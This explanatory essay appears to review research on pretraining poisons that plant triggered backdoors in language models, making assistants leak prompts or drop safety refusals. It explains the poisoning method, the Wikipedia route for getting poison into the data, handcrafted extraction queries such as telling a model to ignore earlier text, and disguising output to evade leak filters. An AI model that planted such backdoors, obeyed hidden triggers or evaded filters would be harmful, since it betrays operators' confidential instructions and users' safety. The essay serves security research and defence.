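# Pretraining poisons that trigger system-prompt leakage or bypass safety training

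## Pretraining, safety training and triggered backdoors

Pretraining poisoning is an attack that tampers with the text a language model first learns from. Developers pretrain large models on trillions of tokens (words and pieces of words), mostly from the public web, where anyone can write. An attacker who gets enough of the right text into that data may be able to make the finished assistant behave normally until a certain string appears in its input, and then do what the attacker chose. The attacker might want the assistant to recite the confidential instructions a company has given it, or to answer a request its developer trained it to refuse.

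In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested poisons for both prompt leakage and bypassing safety training, and got opposite results. They trained models of up to 7 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, poisoning 0.1% of the tokens for each attack. They then gave the models ordinary assistant training, which included training to refuse harmful requests. The larger models that had been poisoned to copy their input still did so when triggered. The models poisoned to comply with harmful requests were not measurably less safe than unpoisoned ones. It is puzzling that only one of the behaviors survived, since the share of poison and the later training were the same for both.

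### What each stage of training changes

During pretraining, a model repeatedly predicts the next token in a stretch of text. For a document with tokens x₁, x₂, x₃, …, training adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) to lower the sum of −log p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁). Each term is large when the model gave the actual next token a low probability. The formula weights every token equally, whether the statement it belongs to is true or false, and whether it comes from an encyclopedia article or a poison document, which is a text that an attacker has placed in the training data to teach a chosen behaviour.

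Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text instead of answering it. Post-training is all the later training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant or agent. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was" to the base model Llama 3.1 405B. The model names George W. Bush, then goes on to the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model of the same size, answers in two sentences and stops.

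Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers train the model on example prompts paired with the responses they want. The loss is the same as in pretraining, except that developers mask the prompt so that only the response tokens count. They also use a lower learning rate, which scales each adjustment to the weights. For OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, Lambert gives a peak learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴ in pretraining and 1 × 10⁻⁵ in SFT, thirty times lower. SFT mostly teaches the model a format, in which it answers a question and then stops.

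Preference training works on whole responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and developers train a reward model to give each response a score r. They fit the scores so that a person prefers response A to response B with probability σ(r_A − r_B), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The assistant then generates responses, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

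Direct preference optimization (DPO) achieves a similar result without a separate reward model. It uses the same kind of pairs and the same formula, but replaces r with β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)). This measures how much more probable response y to prompt x has become under the model in training, π, than it was under the starting model, π₀; β is a constant set by the developers. Training then raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. According to Lambert, preference training largely changes style and the subtler parts of behaviour, and unlike SFT it gives the model examples of what to avoid. A newer kind of reinforcement learning replaces the reward model with an automatic check, such as whether the answer to a mathematical problem is right.

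Safety training is the part of post-training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. It happens during SFT, through examples whose target response is a refusal, and during preference training, through pairs in which the safer response is marked as preferred.

These stages differ greatly in size. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that the open model family of the same name was pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then trained on 100 billion tokens of more selective data and another 50 or 100 billion to extend it to long documents, all before post-training. An experiment in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reuses the Olmo 3 recipe for SFT and DPO, with 2.1 million SFT examples and 150,000 DPO pairs. Post-training still makes more than superficial changes, as Lambert argues. He estimates that it took only about 5% of the computation behind DeepSeek R1, an early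 reasoning model, but he expects post-training's share to keep growing.

Post-training may leave a planted behaviour intact or weaken it. Clean post-training data do not contain the attacker's string, so no example corrects the planted response, and reinforcement learning cannot penalise a response that never occurs. But the behaviours learned in post-training share the same weights as the planted one, so learning them may damage it. Experiments are needed to determine which effect is stronger.

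### Chat template, system prompt and context

An assistant is still a model that continues a sequence of tokens, according to Hugging Face's developer guide *Chat templates*. A chat template therefore turns the conversation into a single sequence. It wraps each message in markers that show whether the message comes from the system, the user or the assistant, and it ends with the marker that opens the assistant's turn, after which the model writes. Different families of models use different markers, and Hugging Face warns that a model performs drastically worse with the wrong ones.

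The system message comes first and holds the system prompt, which contains the operator's instructions for this particular deployment. Lambert's example describes the model as a friendly chatbot who talks like a pirate. A bank's system prompt would be longer, and the bank might not want competitors or fraudsters to read it. Users do not normally see the system prompt, but the model processes it in the same stream of tokens as the conversation, documents and tool results. This whole stream is called the context.

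The US standards agency, NIST (2025), traces many security weaknesses in language-model applications to the fact that instructions and data reach the model through one channel. This also exposes confidential text in the system prompt to copying attacks. The system prompt is in the context with all the other text, and the model can reproduce it if training has made that a likely response.

### Trigger, payload, backdoor and persistence

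A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears when a trigger is present and otherwise stays hidden. The trigger is a string or other feature of the input, and the payload is the output or action it is meant to produce. In a context-extraction backdoor, the payload is a verbatim copy of text in the context. In a jailbreak backdoor, it is compliance with requests that the model would otherwise refuse.

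In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) assume an attacker who wants the model to keep its normal behaviour and abilities whenever the trigger is absent, and they note that typical evaluations can miss such a backdoor. An evaluator who does not know the trigger string is unlikely to type it. Poison can also work without a trigger. Zhang and colleagues, for example, taught models to favour one printer brand over another for every user who asked.

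A backdoor persists if the poison still has a measurable effect after post-training, compared with an unpoisoned model. Zhang and colleagues applied this test after SFT and DPO. The comparison is necessary because clean models also sometimes leak prompts and give unsafe answers, so a raw count of failures would overstate the poison's effect. The test is fairly lenient, since a small effect passes it. The result also depends on the metric, which for the jailbreak was the rate of unsafe answers.

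### From a web page to an assistant

In a harmless example from Zhang and colleagues, the attacker publishes a page containing a made-up chat. The user asks for all the countries in Europe in alphabetical order and puts the trigger straight after the question, and the assistant repeats the question word for word. Other pages use the same trigger with different questions, which the assistant also repeats. A crawler collects the pages, and they end up scattered through the corpus among billions of ordinary tokens.

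During pretraining, the model trains on these pages as it does on any others. After the trigger and the marker for the assistant's turn, each page repeats its question in full. The questions vary from page to page, so memorising one reply does not help the model predict the next, but copying the question does. By the end of pretraining, the largest model in the experiment had learned to copy. When it received the trigger after an instruction that was not in the poison, it repeated the instruction almost word for word.

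The developer, unaware of the poison, then runs SFT and DPO on clean conversations. The finished assistant lists the countries of Europe when a user asks for them, but repeats the question when the user asks again with the trigger added.

Repeating a user's question back to them is harmless, but the copying might extend to text the user has not seen, such as the system prompt. That would require further generalisation, because the assistant in these poison documents only repeated what the user had written.

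### What the attacker controls

In their threat model, Zhang and colleagues assume that the attacker can add documents with any content to the pretraining corpus, up to a fixed poisoning rate, which is the share of poisoned tokens among all training tokens. At a rate of 0.1%, a billion of every trillion tokens are poisoned, or 100 million in this experiment's corpus. The documents land at random positions, so the attacker cannot make the model see them last, when little clean text would follow. The attacker does not know the model's architecture or its tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) and has no control over post-training.

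In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) make the same assumptions for an attack on agents that run commands on a computer. They also specify that the attacker doesn't know the mixture of clean data, the details of optimization, the system prompt or the software around the agent. They assume only that the poison gets into the corpus, which an attacker might achieve by editing Wikipedia shortly before someone takes a snapshot of it.

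Not knowing the chat template is probably the most awkward of these limits, because the attacker wants the payload to appear in a conversation format that is absent from the poison. Zhang and colleagues therefore wrote their made-up chats in the templates of five existing models, including Llama-2 and Gemma, and left out the template their own assistants would use. That template's markers were special tokens, while the poison spelled out its markers as ordinary text, so any effect that survived had to transfer from the imitated templates to the real one.

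An attacker who can reach the fine-tuning data has an easier job, because the poison enters after pretraining and sits among perhaps a few million examples. Zhang and colleagues accept that such attacks are stronger but consider them less practical, because companies curate their post-training data heavily and often check it by hand. Souly and colleagues are less dismissive, because outside contractors often supply this data and an attacker could infiltrate them, though researchers know less about how feasible that is.

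An attacker with access to the weights can train the backdoor in directly, without having to get poisoned text into someone else's training data, and then offer the model to others to build on. NIST calls this model poisoning, as distinct from data poisoning.

Some researchers have planted a backdoor by fine-tuning a model on large amounts of malicious data and found that the backdoor survived safety training. This shows that safety training can fail to remove a backdoor. Zhang and colleagues object that it leaves open whether text scattered through a web corpus could produce a backdoor that strong.

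Attackers also target system prompts and refusals through prompts alone, without access to training. NIST uses "prompt extraction" for attempts to obtain the system instructions through queries, and defines a jailbreak as a prompting attack that bypasses the restrictions on a model's output. These prompts exploit tendencies the model already has. For example, some use its tendency to follow instructions to override its training to refuse. The attacker has to search for wording that works, and wording that works on one clean model may well work on another.

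A trigger can be a meaningless string. Its effect comes from documents planted in the pretraining corpus long before, so a clean model should not respond to it with the payload. The attacker still needs a way to get the trigger into the context at the time of use, whether a user types it or the assistant reads it in a document. But the attacker no longer has to search for a prompt whose wording works. To measure this advantage, Zhang and colleagues compared the trigger on poisoned models with a handcrafted extraction prompt on clean ones.

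## The 2024 OLMo experiment: a trigger that makes the model repeat its context

To compare a trigger with a handcrafted prompt, researchers need pairs of models that differ only in whether their pretraining data contained the poison. Published models don't come in such pairs, so Zhang and colleagues trained their own. They used the same setup for all four attacks, which aimed to make a model copy its context, comply with harmful requests, favour a brand or a false fact, or answer in gibberish. Each attack had its own set of models, so the models poisoned to copy their context contained no other poison.

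### Five models and 100 billion tokens

Zhang and colleagues based their models on the design of the first OLMo. They used its standard sizes of 1 billion and 7 billion parameters and added three more by changing the number and width of the layers. They trained all five models on 100 billion tokens sampled from Dolma, the corpus used to train the original OLMo. The benchmark column below gives the unpoisoned models' average accuracy on eight standard tests before post-training. Tokens per parameter is 100 billion divided by the number of parameters.

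| Parameters | Layers | Width | Tokens per parameter | Benchmark average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 604 million | 16 | 1,536 | 166 | 47% |
| 1 billion | 16 | 2,048 | 100 | 49% |
| 2 billion | 20 | 2,560 | 50 | 50% |
| 4 billion | 26 | 3,072 | 25 | 50% |
| 7 billion | 32 | 4,096 | 14 | 51% |

The "Chinchilla" rule of thumb recommends about 20 training tokens per parameter to make the best use of a given amount of computing. The smallest model therefore had about eight times the recommended amount of text, and the largest had somewhat less than recommended.

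Zhang and colleagues kept the original OLMo's settings but trained for only 5% as many steps. They compressed the learning-rate schedule to match, so each model completed a full schedule instead of stopping partway through a longer one. They consider the loss of ability small enough for these models to stand in for fully trained ones. This is harder to accept for the largest model, which has 7 billion parameters. It averages 51% on the same tests, while the original OLMo of that size averages 63% and even the original 1-billion-parameter OLMo reaches 56%.

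Every model's data contained 100 million tokens of poison, so larger models were not trained on more of it than smaller ones.

Zhang and colleagues defend the 0.1% poisoning rate as practical by pointing to Wikipedia. According to earlier research by Carlini and others, an attacker could alter at least 6.5% of English Wikipedia in time for a snapshot. Wikipedia makes up 4.3% of OLMo's pretraining data, so the attacker could poison up to 0.27% of the whole corpus. Reaching 0.1% would take more than a third of those edits, a very large vandalism campaign. An attacker with other sources of text, such as their own websites, would need fewer Wikipedia edits.

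Zhang and colleagues broadly followed Meta's Llama 3 recipe for post-training. They first ran SFT on two public datasets, using OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations, for helpfulness and HH-RLHF, a set of human preference comparisons, for safety. From HH-RLHF they used the responses that people had preferred, after removing unsafe ones with Llama Guard 2, a classifier that labels unsafe text. They then ran DPO on the same two datasets. This gave them three versions of each model, one after pretraining, one after SFT, and one after SFT and DPO.

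### The poison documents

Each poison document for this attack is a short made-up chat, like the one about the countries of Europe. That example is perhaps 30 tokens long, including its markers. If every document were that short, 100 million tokens would hold about three million documents.

The chats imitated the templates of GPT-3.5-Turbo, Llama 2, Llama 3, Gemma and Falcon. The pretrained models learned these templates as well as the copying, and could reproduce the markers perfectly. But the researchers tested the models as assistants with OLMo's own template, so a model that had learned to copy only when it saw, say, Falcon's markers would not have copied anything in that test.

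The questions in the poison came from OpenAssistant, the same dataset that later supplied the SFT conversations. So the model may have been trained on the same question twice, first in the poison with the trigger and a copy of the question, then in SFT without the trigger and with a real answer. This could have weakened the copying or sharpened the contrast between triggered and ordinary questions. To create the same overlap, a real attacker would have to guess which public dataset a developer would use, and OpenAssistant would be a reasonable guess.

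Zhang and colleagues tested with instructions from a different dataset, Unnatural Instructions, which a language model had generated from human-written examples. The triggered model therefore had to copy text that was not in the poison.

### How to score a leak

A copy can be nearly right, so Zhang and colleagues scored how much of the prompt came back. Let p be the prompt and g the text that the model generates. Their score is

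leakage(p, g) = LCS(p, g) / |p|

where |p| is the number of tokens in the prompt and LCS(p, g) is the length of the longest common subsequence. That is the longest list of tokens that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. A score of 100% means that the whole prompt is in the output, in order.

Suppose that the prompt is "Name three birds that live near the rivers of Scotland", and count each of its ten words as one token. An attacker adds the trigger and samples four replies:

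| Reply | Words in common, in order | Leakage | Best so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Three birds that live there are the dipper, the heron and the kingfisher." | 5 | 50% | 50% |
| "Name three birds that live near rivers in Scotland." | 8 | 80% | 80% |
| "Sorry, I cannot help with that." | 1 | 10% | 80% |
| "Name three birds that live near the rivers of Scotland. Note:" | 10 | 100% | 100% |

The first reply answers the question and leaks nothing, but it scores 50% because people tend to reuse the words of a question when they answer it. A leakage score of 50% across many prompts could therefore mean that half of the prompts leak completely, or that the model is mostly answering the questions. This problem is smaller when prompts are long and answers are short.

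The stray "Note:" in the last reply doesn't lower the score, which is divided by the length of the prompt and ignores any extra output. In one published example, from the 7-billion-parameter model after SFT and DPO, the instruction is to judge whether an event could plausibly have happened to a character in a story. Given the trigger, the assistant repeats the instruction exactly, then adds stray symbols and a note about the purpose of the question. This extra text doesn't lower the score either, and it would hardly matter to an attacker who wants the prompt.

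The "best so far" column is what Zhang and colleagues call cumulative leakage. They sampled ten replies to each test instruction and kept the highest score, assuming that an attacker can query a model several times. With more samples, the best score can rise but never fall, for clean models as well as poisoned ones. A high score after ten samples therefore means little unless it is compared with a clean model's score after ten samples.

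The same formula can be applied to an output from before post-training. Zhang and colleagues print a reply from the poisoned 7-billion-parameter base model and describe it as an exact copy of a 50-token prompt, but the printed reply is missing 15 of the prompt's 39 words from the middle, including the sentence on where the answers should come from. Counted in words, the leakage is 24/39, or about 62%. The model may have skipped the passage, or it may have been left out by mistake when the figure was prepared.

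### The handcrafted attack

The attacks used for comparison came from *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models* (Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito, 2023), an earlier paper by three of the same researchers. They studied services that place a secret prompt before the user's input. They wrote five attack queries by hand. The simplest is a request to repeat all the sentences in the conversation, and others add an instruction to ignore what came before or text that imitates the beginning of a compliant answer. They then used GPT-4 to generate 100 more queries by paraphrasing these five. Running all 105 queries against one secret prompt cost less than a dollar on GPT-4.

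The attacker in that study could not check replies against the secret prompt, so the researchers also needed a way to pick one reply out of 105. They trained a small model to estimate how much of the prompt each reply contained, given all the other replies. If different queries produce the same text, the attacked model probably isn't making it up. They counted a prompt as approximately extracted if the chosen reply had a leakage of at least 90%, and as exactly extracted if the reply contained every sentence of the prompt word for word.

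These simple attacks worked on all eleven models tested. The average rate of approximate extraction ranged from 68% for Alpaca-7B, an early instruction-following model, to 95% for the largest Llama 2 chat model. For GPT-4 it was 86%. Models with higher scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, were slightly easier to extract from, with a correlation of 0.28. This makes sense because a handcrafted query is an instruction that the model has to be able to follow.

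The 2024 comparison borrowed only the queries and the leakage formula. It used the leakage score itself instead of a 90% threshold, and it took the best of ten replies by checking each against the true prompt. A real attacker would have to work out which of the ten was right, though this may not be hard, since replies that agree with each other are probably correct for a backdoor as well. Zhang and colleagues do not specify which of the handwritten queries they used on the clean models. The choice could matter, because the original attack worked well partly by trying many wordings, and ten samples from a single wording would lose that benefit.

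### Results

Zhang and colleagues report in the first version of their paper, from October 2024, that poisoned models with more than 1 billion parameters leaked more of their prompts when triggered than clean models of the same size leaked under the handcrafted attack. The handcrafted attack did slightly better at 604 million parameters. The result for the 1-billion-parameter model is less clear, because they claim the advantage for models with more than 1 billion parameters in one sentence and for every size above 604 million in another.

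They plot the leakage as curves and give no percentages in the text. The curves cover one to ten samples, for models after SFT alone and after SFT with DPO. Readers can therefore use the text to rank the two attacks at each size, but not to tell how large the difference is.

The poisoned models' leakage also grew faster as the researchers drew more samples. If each reply independently has probability q of being a full copy, the chance of at least one full copy in ten replies is 1 − (1 − q)¹⁰. A hypothetical q of 5% gives a 40% chance, and a q of 20% gives 89%. A backdoor can therefore be useful without working every time, provided that its failures are random. If a model always fails on the same prompts, drawing more samples doesn't help.

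The smallest model's result does not show that post-training removed its backdoor. The direct test of persistence is to give the trigger to both the poisoned model and a clean one. Zhang and colleagues instead gave the clean models a handcrafted attack, so a poisoned model could copy far more than it would have without the poison and still leak less than the clean model. But without scores for clean models on the trigger, it is hard to tell how much of the smallest model's leakage came from ordinary answers that happened to reuse the prompt's words. This matters less for the larger models, because leaking more than clean models did under an attack designed to extract prompts is good evidence that the trigger had an effect.

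In the 2024 version of the paper, Zhang and colleagues suggest that the backdoor does better in larger models because they pick up malicious patterns more readily during pretraining. In the version published at the ICLR conference in 2025, they suggest instead that larger models are more vulnerable because they follow instructions better. But better instruction-following should help the handcrafted attack too, so the second explanation works only if it helps the backdoor more. The experiment doesn't directly test either explanation, and it covers only five model sizes, whose benchmark averages lie within four percentage points of each other. For their other three attacks, Zhang and colleagues found no pattern that model size clearly explained.

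Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) provide independent support for the basic finding in *Train Once, Answer All*. They planted the same backdoor in a 1.5-billion-parameter model built on the newer OLMo 2 design and trained on 210 billion tokens. This was one of ten experiments they ran in a single training run to save money. The poison for this backdoor and the gibberish one totaled 235 million tokens, or 0.11% of the data. When they added the trigger, the model leaked a significantly larger fraction of its prompts.

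This model had about 140 tokens per parameter, far more than the larger models in the 2024 experiment, so the copying doesn't seem to result from training on too little text. To check whether the other nine experiments interfered with the poison, Bordt and Pawelczyk developed a test based on further training from a checkpoint. They found the interactions to be negligible.

### How much of an advantage is it?

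The trigger may outperform a handcrafted attack more easily on these models than it would on better ones. In the 2023 study, handcrafted queries approximately extracted 99.4% of the prompts from Llama 2's 7-billion-parameter chat model when the prompts came from Unnatural Instructions, the same dataset that supplied the test instructions in 2024. The 2023 study differed in using 105 queries and a secret prompt, but a backdoor could hardly improve on that figure. The clean OLMo models had much less training and probably followed the handcrafted query less reliably, which left room for the trigger to do better.

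The trigger would be more useful to an attacker against an assistant that resists extraction queries. A developer can train a model to decline requests to repeat its instructions and can look for such requests in the user's messages, but a meaningless string doesn't resemble a request. Zhang and colleagues did not test this case, since their clean models had no instructions to keep anything secret and no special training against extraction.

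The handcrafted attack is more flexible in one respect, because the attacker can change the query to get around an output filter. Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito tested a simple defence in which the service returns nothing if the output shares five consecutive tokens with the secret prompt. The filter cut the extraction rate of their ordinary queries to zero on the three models for which they report the result, including GPT-4. But when they told the model to disguise its output in a way they could reverse, the largest Llama 2 chat model still leaked between 68% and 80% of the prompts, depending on the dataset.

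An attacker who relies on prompts can change the request when a filter blocks the output. The poisoner, however, chose the payload before pretraining, and in this experiment it is a verbatim copy of the context, which the filter is designed to catch. An attacker might combine the trigger with an instruction to disguise the copy, but the poison did not train the model to do both at once.

Filtering the training data looks harder. Zhang and colleagues argue that the poisoned documents would probably get past most of the filters that developers apply to web text, because the documents are in plain English and contain no toxic language or leftover web code. The researchers did not test this on any filters. However, each document consists of a sentence, the same odd string and the sentence again, so a developer who suspected this attack could search for that pattern.

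### Limits of the experiment

Zhang and colleagues tested the context-extraction poison only at a rate of 0.1%. Because pretraining is expensive, they searched for the lowest effective rate only for the gibberish attack, which was their strongest. The minimum rate for context extraction could be much lower than 0.1% or only slightly lower. Copying the context is arguably harder than producing random characters, since the output has to match the input, so the gibberish threshold is not a safe guide.

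The training run was also too short to show how the attack would work in a full OLMo run. At the same poisoning rate, a full run would include about 2 billion tokens of poison, twenty times as many as here, and would produce a more capable model. Zhang and colleagues expect both capability and the effect of the poison to increase with longer training. But the model would also see twenty times as much clean text, so the copying could become more or less reliable depending on how these effects balance. Bordt and Pawelczyk's longer run is encouraging for the attacker, but it is only about a tenth of the length of the full one.

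The test prompts were also fairly short. The base model's example had 50 tokens, and the other published example is a few sentences long, while a commercial assistant's system prompt can run to many pages. Copying errors accumulate over a long text, and the model has to track its position, so good results on short prompts may not hold for long ones.

A more serious limit is that the model in the experiment repeated only the user's own message. The paper opens with a sketch in which the system prompt contains a secret number, the user asks for the capital of France and adds the trigger, and the assistant recites the secret. Zhang and colleagues label this sketch as an illustration of the attack's goal.

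The two cases might be similar. To copy a system prompt, the model would have to start copying before the marker that opens the user's turn, and reproduce text from a speaker who never appears in the published poison example. A model could have learned to "repeat the user's message" or to "repeat everything so far". Both rules fit poison documents like the published one equally well, because the user's message is the only text before the reply. They also predict the same result on the test instructions, which the published examples show as a single user message. The rules predict different results only when the context includes a system prompt, because only the second would make the assistant reveal the operator's instructions.

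## The 2024 OLMo experiment: a trigger meant to switch off refusals

Zhang and colleagues trained a separate set of five models to test whether a trigger could switch off refusals. They used the same model sizes, clean data, poisoning rate and post-training as in the copying experiment, and changed only the poison documents and the scoring. After post-training, the trigger did not make these models measurably less safe, though it often made them incoherent. The 2024 and 2025 versions of the paper give opposite explanations for this result.

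### The poison documents

Each poison document is a made-up chat in which the user makes a harmful request, the trigger follows, and the assistant gives an unsafe answer. The requests come from HH-RLHF, a preference dataset that Zhang and colleagues also used for safety training. They wanted a universal backdoor, in which one trigger works after any harmful request.

As a harmless equivalent, suppose a developer trains an assistant never to reveal how films end. The poison documents would show users asking about the endings of many films, with the trigger after each question, and the assistant revealing them. The attacker would hope that the trigger also worked for films not in the poison documents.

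The unsafe reply in the one published example is about 140 words long, hedged and repetitive. The whole document is perhaps 200 tokens long, compared with about 30 for the copying example. If both examples are typical, 100 million tokens would hold about 500,000 jailbreak documents or about three million copying documents.

The poison and the safety data both came from HH-RLHF, so, as in the copying experiment, the same request could appear in both, first with an unsafe answer and then with a safe one. Zhang and colleagues do not say where the unsafe answers came from. HH-RLHF pairs each prompt with a preferred and a rejected reply, so the rejected replies would be an obvious source. If they used those, DPO may later have trained the models against some of the same replies. A real attacker could face the same problem, since HH-RLHF is public and Hu and colleagues also used it for safety training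 in 2026.

This poison is probably easier to filter out than the copying poison, because its answers are openly harmful. Zhang and colleagues concede that toxicity filters might catch some of it. But they point out that the original OLMo developers did not filter Wikipedia articles for toxicity, so poison on Wikipedia would have avoided that check.

### How to score a jailbreak

Zhang and colleagues tested the post-trained models on JailbreakBench, a public benchmark of harmful requests. They put the trigger after each request and used Llama Guard 2 to label the replies as safe or unsafe. The score is

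unsafe rate = replies labelled unsafe / all replies

The researchers gave the clean models the same requests, with the same trigger, as the poisoned models. The copying experiment lacked this like-for-like comparison. If the jailbreak poison works, the poisoned models should have a higher unsafe rate than the clean ones.

A model can have a low unsafe rate without refusing, because a reply also counts as safe if the model misunderstood the request or wrote nonsense. In the film example, if we counted only the replies that reveal an ending, an assistant that agreed to reveal one and then rambled about something else would get the same score as one that refused.

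Llama Guard 2 had also screened the SFT data, so the models learned from replies that the same classifier had accepted. This may have lowered the unsafe rate for both clean and poisoned models, but there is no obvious reason it would affect one more than the other.

The scoring also favored the attacker less than the best-of-ten score in the copying experiment, because Zhang and colleagues report only the share of replies that were unsafe. An attacker who needs a single harmful answer would care more about the chance of getting at least one in ten tries. If replies are independent, that chance is 26% when 3% of replies are unsafe and 46% when 6% are, so a small difference in the per-reply rate can matter to an attacker who keeps trying.

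### The unsafe rates did not rise

Zhang and colleagues plot the unsafe rates of clean and poisoned models at each model size, both after SFT alone and after SFT and DPO, which gives ten comparisons. They conclude that the poisoned models were no less safe than the clean ones, and name no size or stage as an exception. If the poison had no effect even after SFT alone, DPO cannot be the reason it failed.

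The paper shows the rates of unsafe answers as bars, without printing the values for clean or poisoned models. Readers have the overall conclusion but can't tell exactly how often, for example, a clean 7-billion-parameter model gave an unsafe answer. That baseline matters because a trigger has less room to worsen a model that already answers many harmful requests.

In the 2024 version, Zhang and colleagues worded their conclusion slightly more cautiously, writing that they saw no "consistent evidence" that the poisoned models were less safe. This leaves open the possibility that a few of the ten comparisons showed the poisoned model to be less safe, as some would by chance even if the poison did nothing.

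Chance could also hide a real effect. Suppose that a clean and a poisoned model each answer 100 requests once, and that both have a true unsafe rate of about 20%. The standard error of the difference between their measured rates is

√(2 × 0.2 × 0.8 / 100) ≈ 5.7 percentage points

Differences of up to about 11 points would then be within the usual range of noise. The published text does not give the number of replies per bar, so it is hard to tell how small an effect the experiment could have detected. It probably would have detected a backdoor that worked on most requests, like the gibberish backdoor, which worked on up to 100% of prompts after the same post-training.

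### The trigger often made the model incoherent

The poisoned models did react to the trigger. Zhang and colleagues report that the models' replies to it differed greatly from those of clean models and often became incoherent.

The paper includes two examples from after post-training. In one, the user asks the 7-billion-parameter model for a hateful speech. The model does not refuse. It starts as though it is about to provide the speech, but instead repeats something like a title over and over, mixed with invented words.

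The other example compares a clean and a poisoned model on a request for help getting prescription drugs illegally. The clean model's reply starts with a disclaimer that it is not an expert and refers the user to a professional, then adds some confused remarks about drugs. The poisoned model's reply also starts with a disclaimer, but it soon turns into broken sentences, unrelated names and fragments about deceiving people. Zhang and colleagues call this reply incoherent with "hints of unsafety". The clean model's reply isn't very coherent either, so some of the confusion may come from how little training these models had.

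The incoherence most likely occurred because the poisoned models had learned something about the trigger and some of that learning survived SFT and DPO. General damage from the poison is an unlikely cause, since the poisoned models did not differ significantly from clean ones on the standard benchmarks. The clean model in the second example also received the same trigger, and its response was less incoherent.

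It is less clear how often this happened, because Zhang and colleagues give no rate for the incoherent replies. For another of their attacks, they measured gibberish using perplexity, which is high when a second language model predicts the text poorly. But perplexity would miss some of the incoherent replies here. A phrase repeated many times is easy to predict, so a looping reply could pass as normal text.

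They also do not report what the trigger does after a harmless question. In the poisoned data, the trigger followed only harmful requests. If it makes the model incoherent even after a question about bread, the model has learned to associate the trigger with odd text in general. An effect limited to harmful requests would mean the model has learned something closer to what the attacker wanted.

The incoherence complicates the claim that the jailbreak did not persist. Any measurable change in how the poisoned models respond to the trigger would count as persistence, even though they gave harmful answers no more often than clean models did.

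### Three explanations

The result has at least three possible explanations. Safety training may have erased a backdoor that worked. The model may never have learned to write a coherent harmful answer in the first place. Or the trigger may still weaken the model's refusals, in a way that the classifier doesn't count. The explanations predict different behaviour before and after safety training:

| Explanation | Triggered replies before safety training | Triggered replies after safety training |
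|---|---|---|
| Safety training erased the backdoor | Coherent and harmful | Like those of a clean model |
| The model never learned a coherent harmful answer | Incoherent | Incoherent, or refusals |
| The trigger still weakens refusals, but the classifier misses it | Coherent or incoherent | Fewer refusals than a clean model, but no more replies labelled unsafe |

In October 2024, Zhang and colleagues wrote that conventional safety fine-tuning "overwrites the backdoor", in contrast to earlier work on "sleeper agents", in which backdoors that researchers had fine-tuned into models survived safety training. But if safety training had removed the backdoor completely, the trigger would have affected the poisoned model no more than the clean one, and the poisoned model would not have malfunctioned when it received the trigger. Safety training may have erased only part of the backdoor, suppressing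 the harmful answers but leaving some other reaction to the trigger.

In the version published at ICLR in 2025, Zhang and colleagues reject the explanation that SFT and DPO erased the backdoor. They say the model could not reliably produce the target behaviour even before safety training. Complying with a harmful request requires a coherent answer, and they found that a poisoning rate of 0.1% was not enough to teach this. They suggest that a jailbreak has a higher sample complexity than the other attacks, meaning that a model needs more examples to learn it. In the film example, the assistant would have learned that the trigger calls for a spoiler, but not how to tell the end of a story.

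This explanation fits the incoherent replies better. However, another of their attacks produced fluent chat before post-training. The model they poisoned to favour one printer brand wrote several clear sentences recommending it. That model had an easier task, because GPT-4o had generated the replies in its poison and they covered only 100 comparisons between products or facts. So an inability to chat doesn't fully explain the incoherence, which probably has more to do with the difficulty of writing long answers to a wide range of harmful requests.

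The idea that the trigger still weakens refusals also has some support. The reply to the request for a hateful speech opens with agreement, where a well-trained assistant would decline. If this is typical, the trigger did switch off refusals to some extent, and the model had nothing coherent to offer in their place. An unsafe rate cannot show this, as a made-up case illustrates:

| | Clean model | Poisoned model |
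|---|---|---|
| Coherent replies | 100 | 40 |
| Coherent replies labelled unsafe | 20 | 14 |
| Incoherent replies | 0 | 60 |
| Incoherent replies labelled unsafe | 0 | 6 |
| Overall unsafe rate | 20% | 20% |

The two models have the same score, but the unsafe share of coherent replies has risen from 20% to 35%. Zhang and colleagues do not break down their results this way or report how Llama Guard 2 labelled the replies they print. To check for this effect, they could have counted refusals as well as unsafe replies, and had people judge whether each reply was coherent.

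Two of these explanations can be true together. A model that never learned to write harmful answers may still have learned not to refuse after the trigger.

### What the models did before post-training

Researchers need to know what the poisoned models did before safety training to tell whether that training erased the behavior or the models never learned it. Zhang and colleagues did not measure this and give only sample outputs from that stage. They explain that the success of most of their attacks is hard to measure on pretrained models because the attacks target conversations.

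The paper includes one such sample for the jailbreak, from the 7-billion-parameter model. The user asks for help smuggling drugs, and the trigger follows the request. The model says it doesn't know a good way but offers to help anyway, then soon drifts into a jumble with no usable advice. The opening resembles the published poison document, where the assistant also expresses some doubt before going along with the request. The model may therefore have learned to imitate the poison's style without being able to supply the harmful content.

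One sample is compatible with either account, because even a model that usually gave coherent harmful answers would sometimes produce a bad one. Zhang and colleagues' statement that the model could not reliably produce the behaviour suggests that they looked at many more outputs than they printed. But both versions of the paper contain the same sample, and the later version adds no measurement from before post-training to support the new explanation.

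The caption below the sample also fits poorly with the revised text. It says that the pretrained model "can be effectively poisoned" and lists the jailbreak among the behaviours shown, but the text beside it reports near-perfect results only for copying and for favouring a brand.

Jailbreaks are also difficult to measure before safety training because a pretrained model has not yet learned to refuse, so even a clean one may continue a harmful request with a harmful answer. The effect of a copying trigger is easy to see because a clean model would rarely repeat a whole prompt unasked. Souly and colleagues chose the gibberish backdoor for their own pretraining experiments for a similar reason. Researchers often have to fine-tune a model for the task before they can measure other backdoors, such as compliance with harmful instructions.

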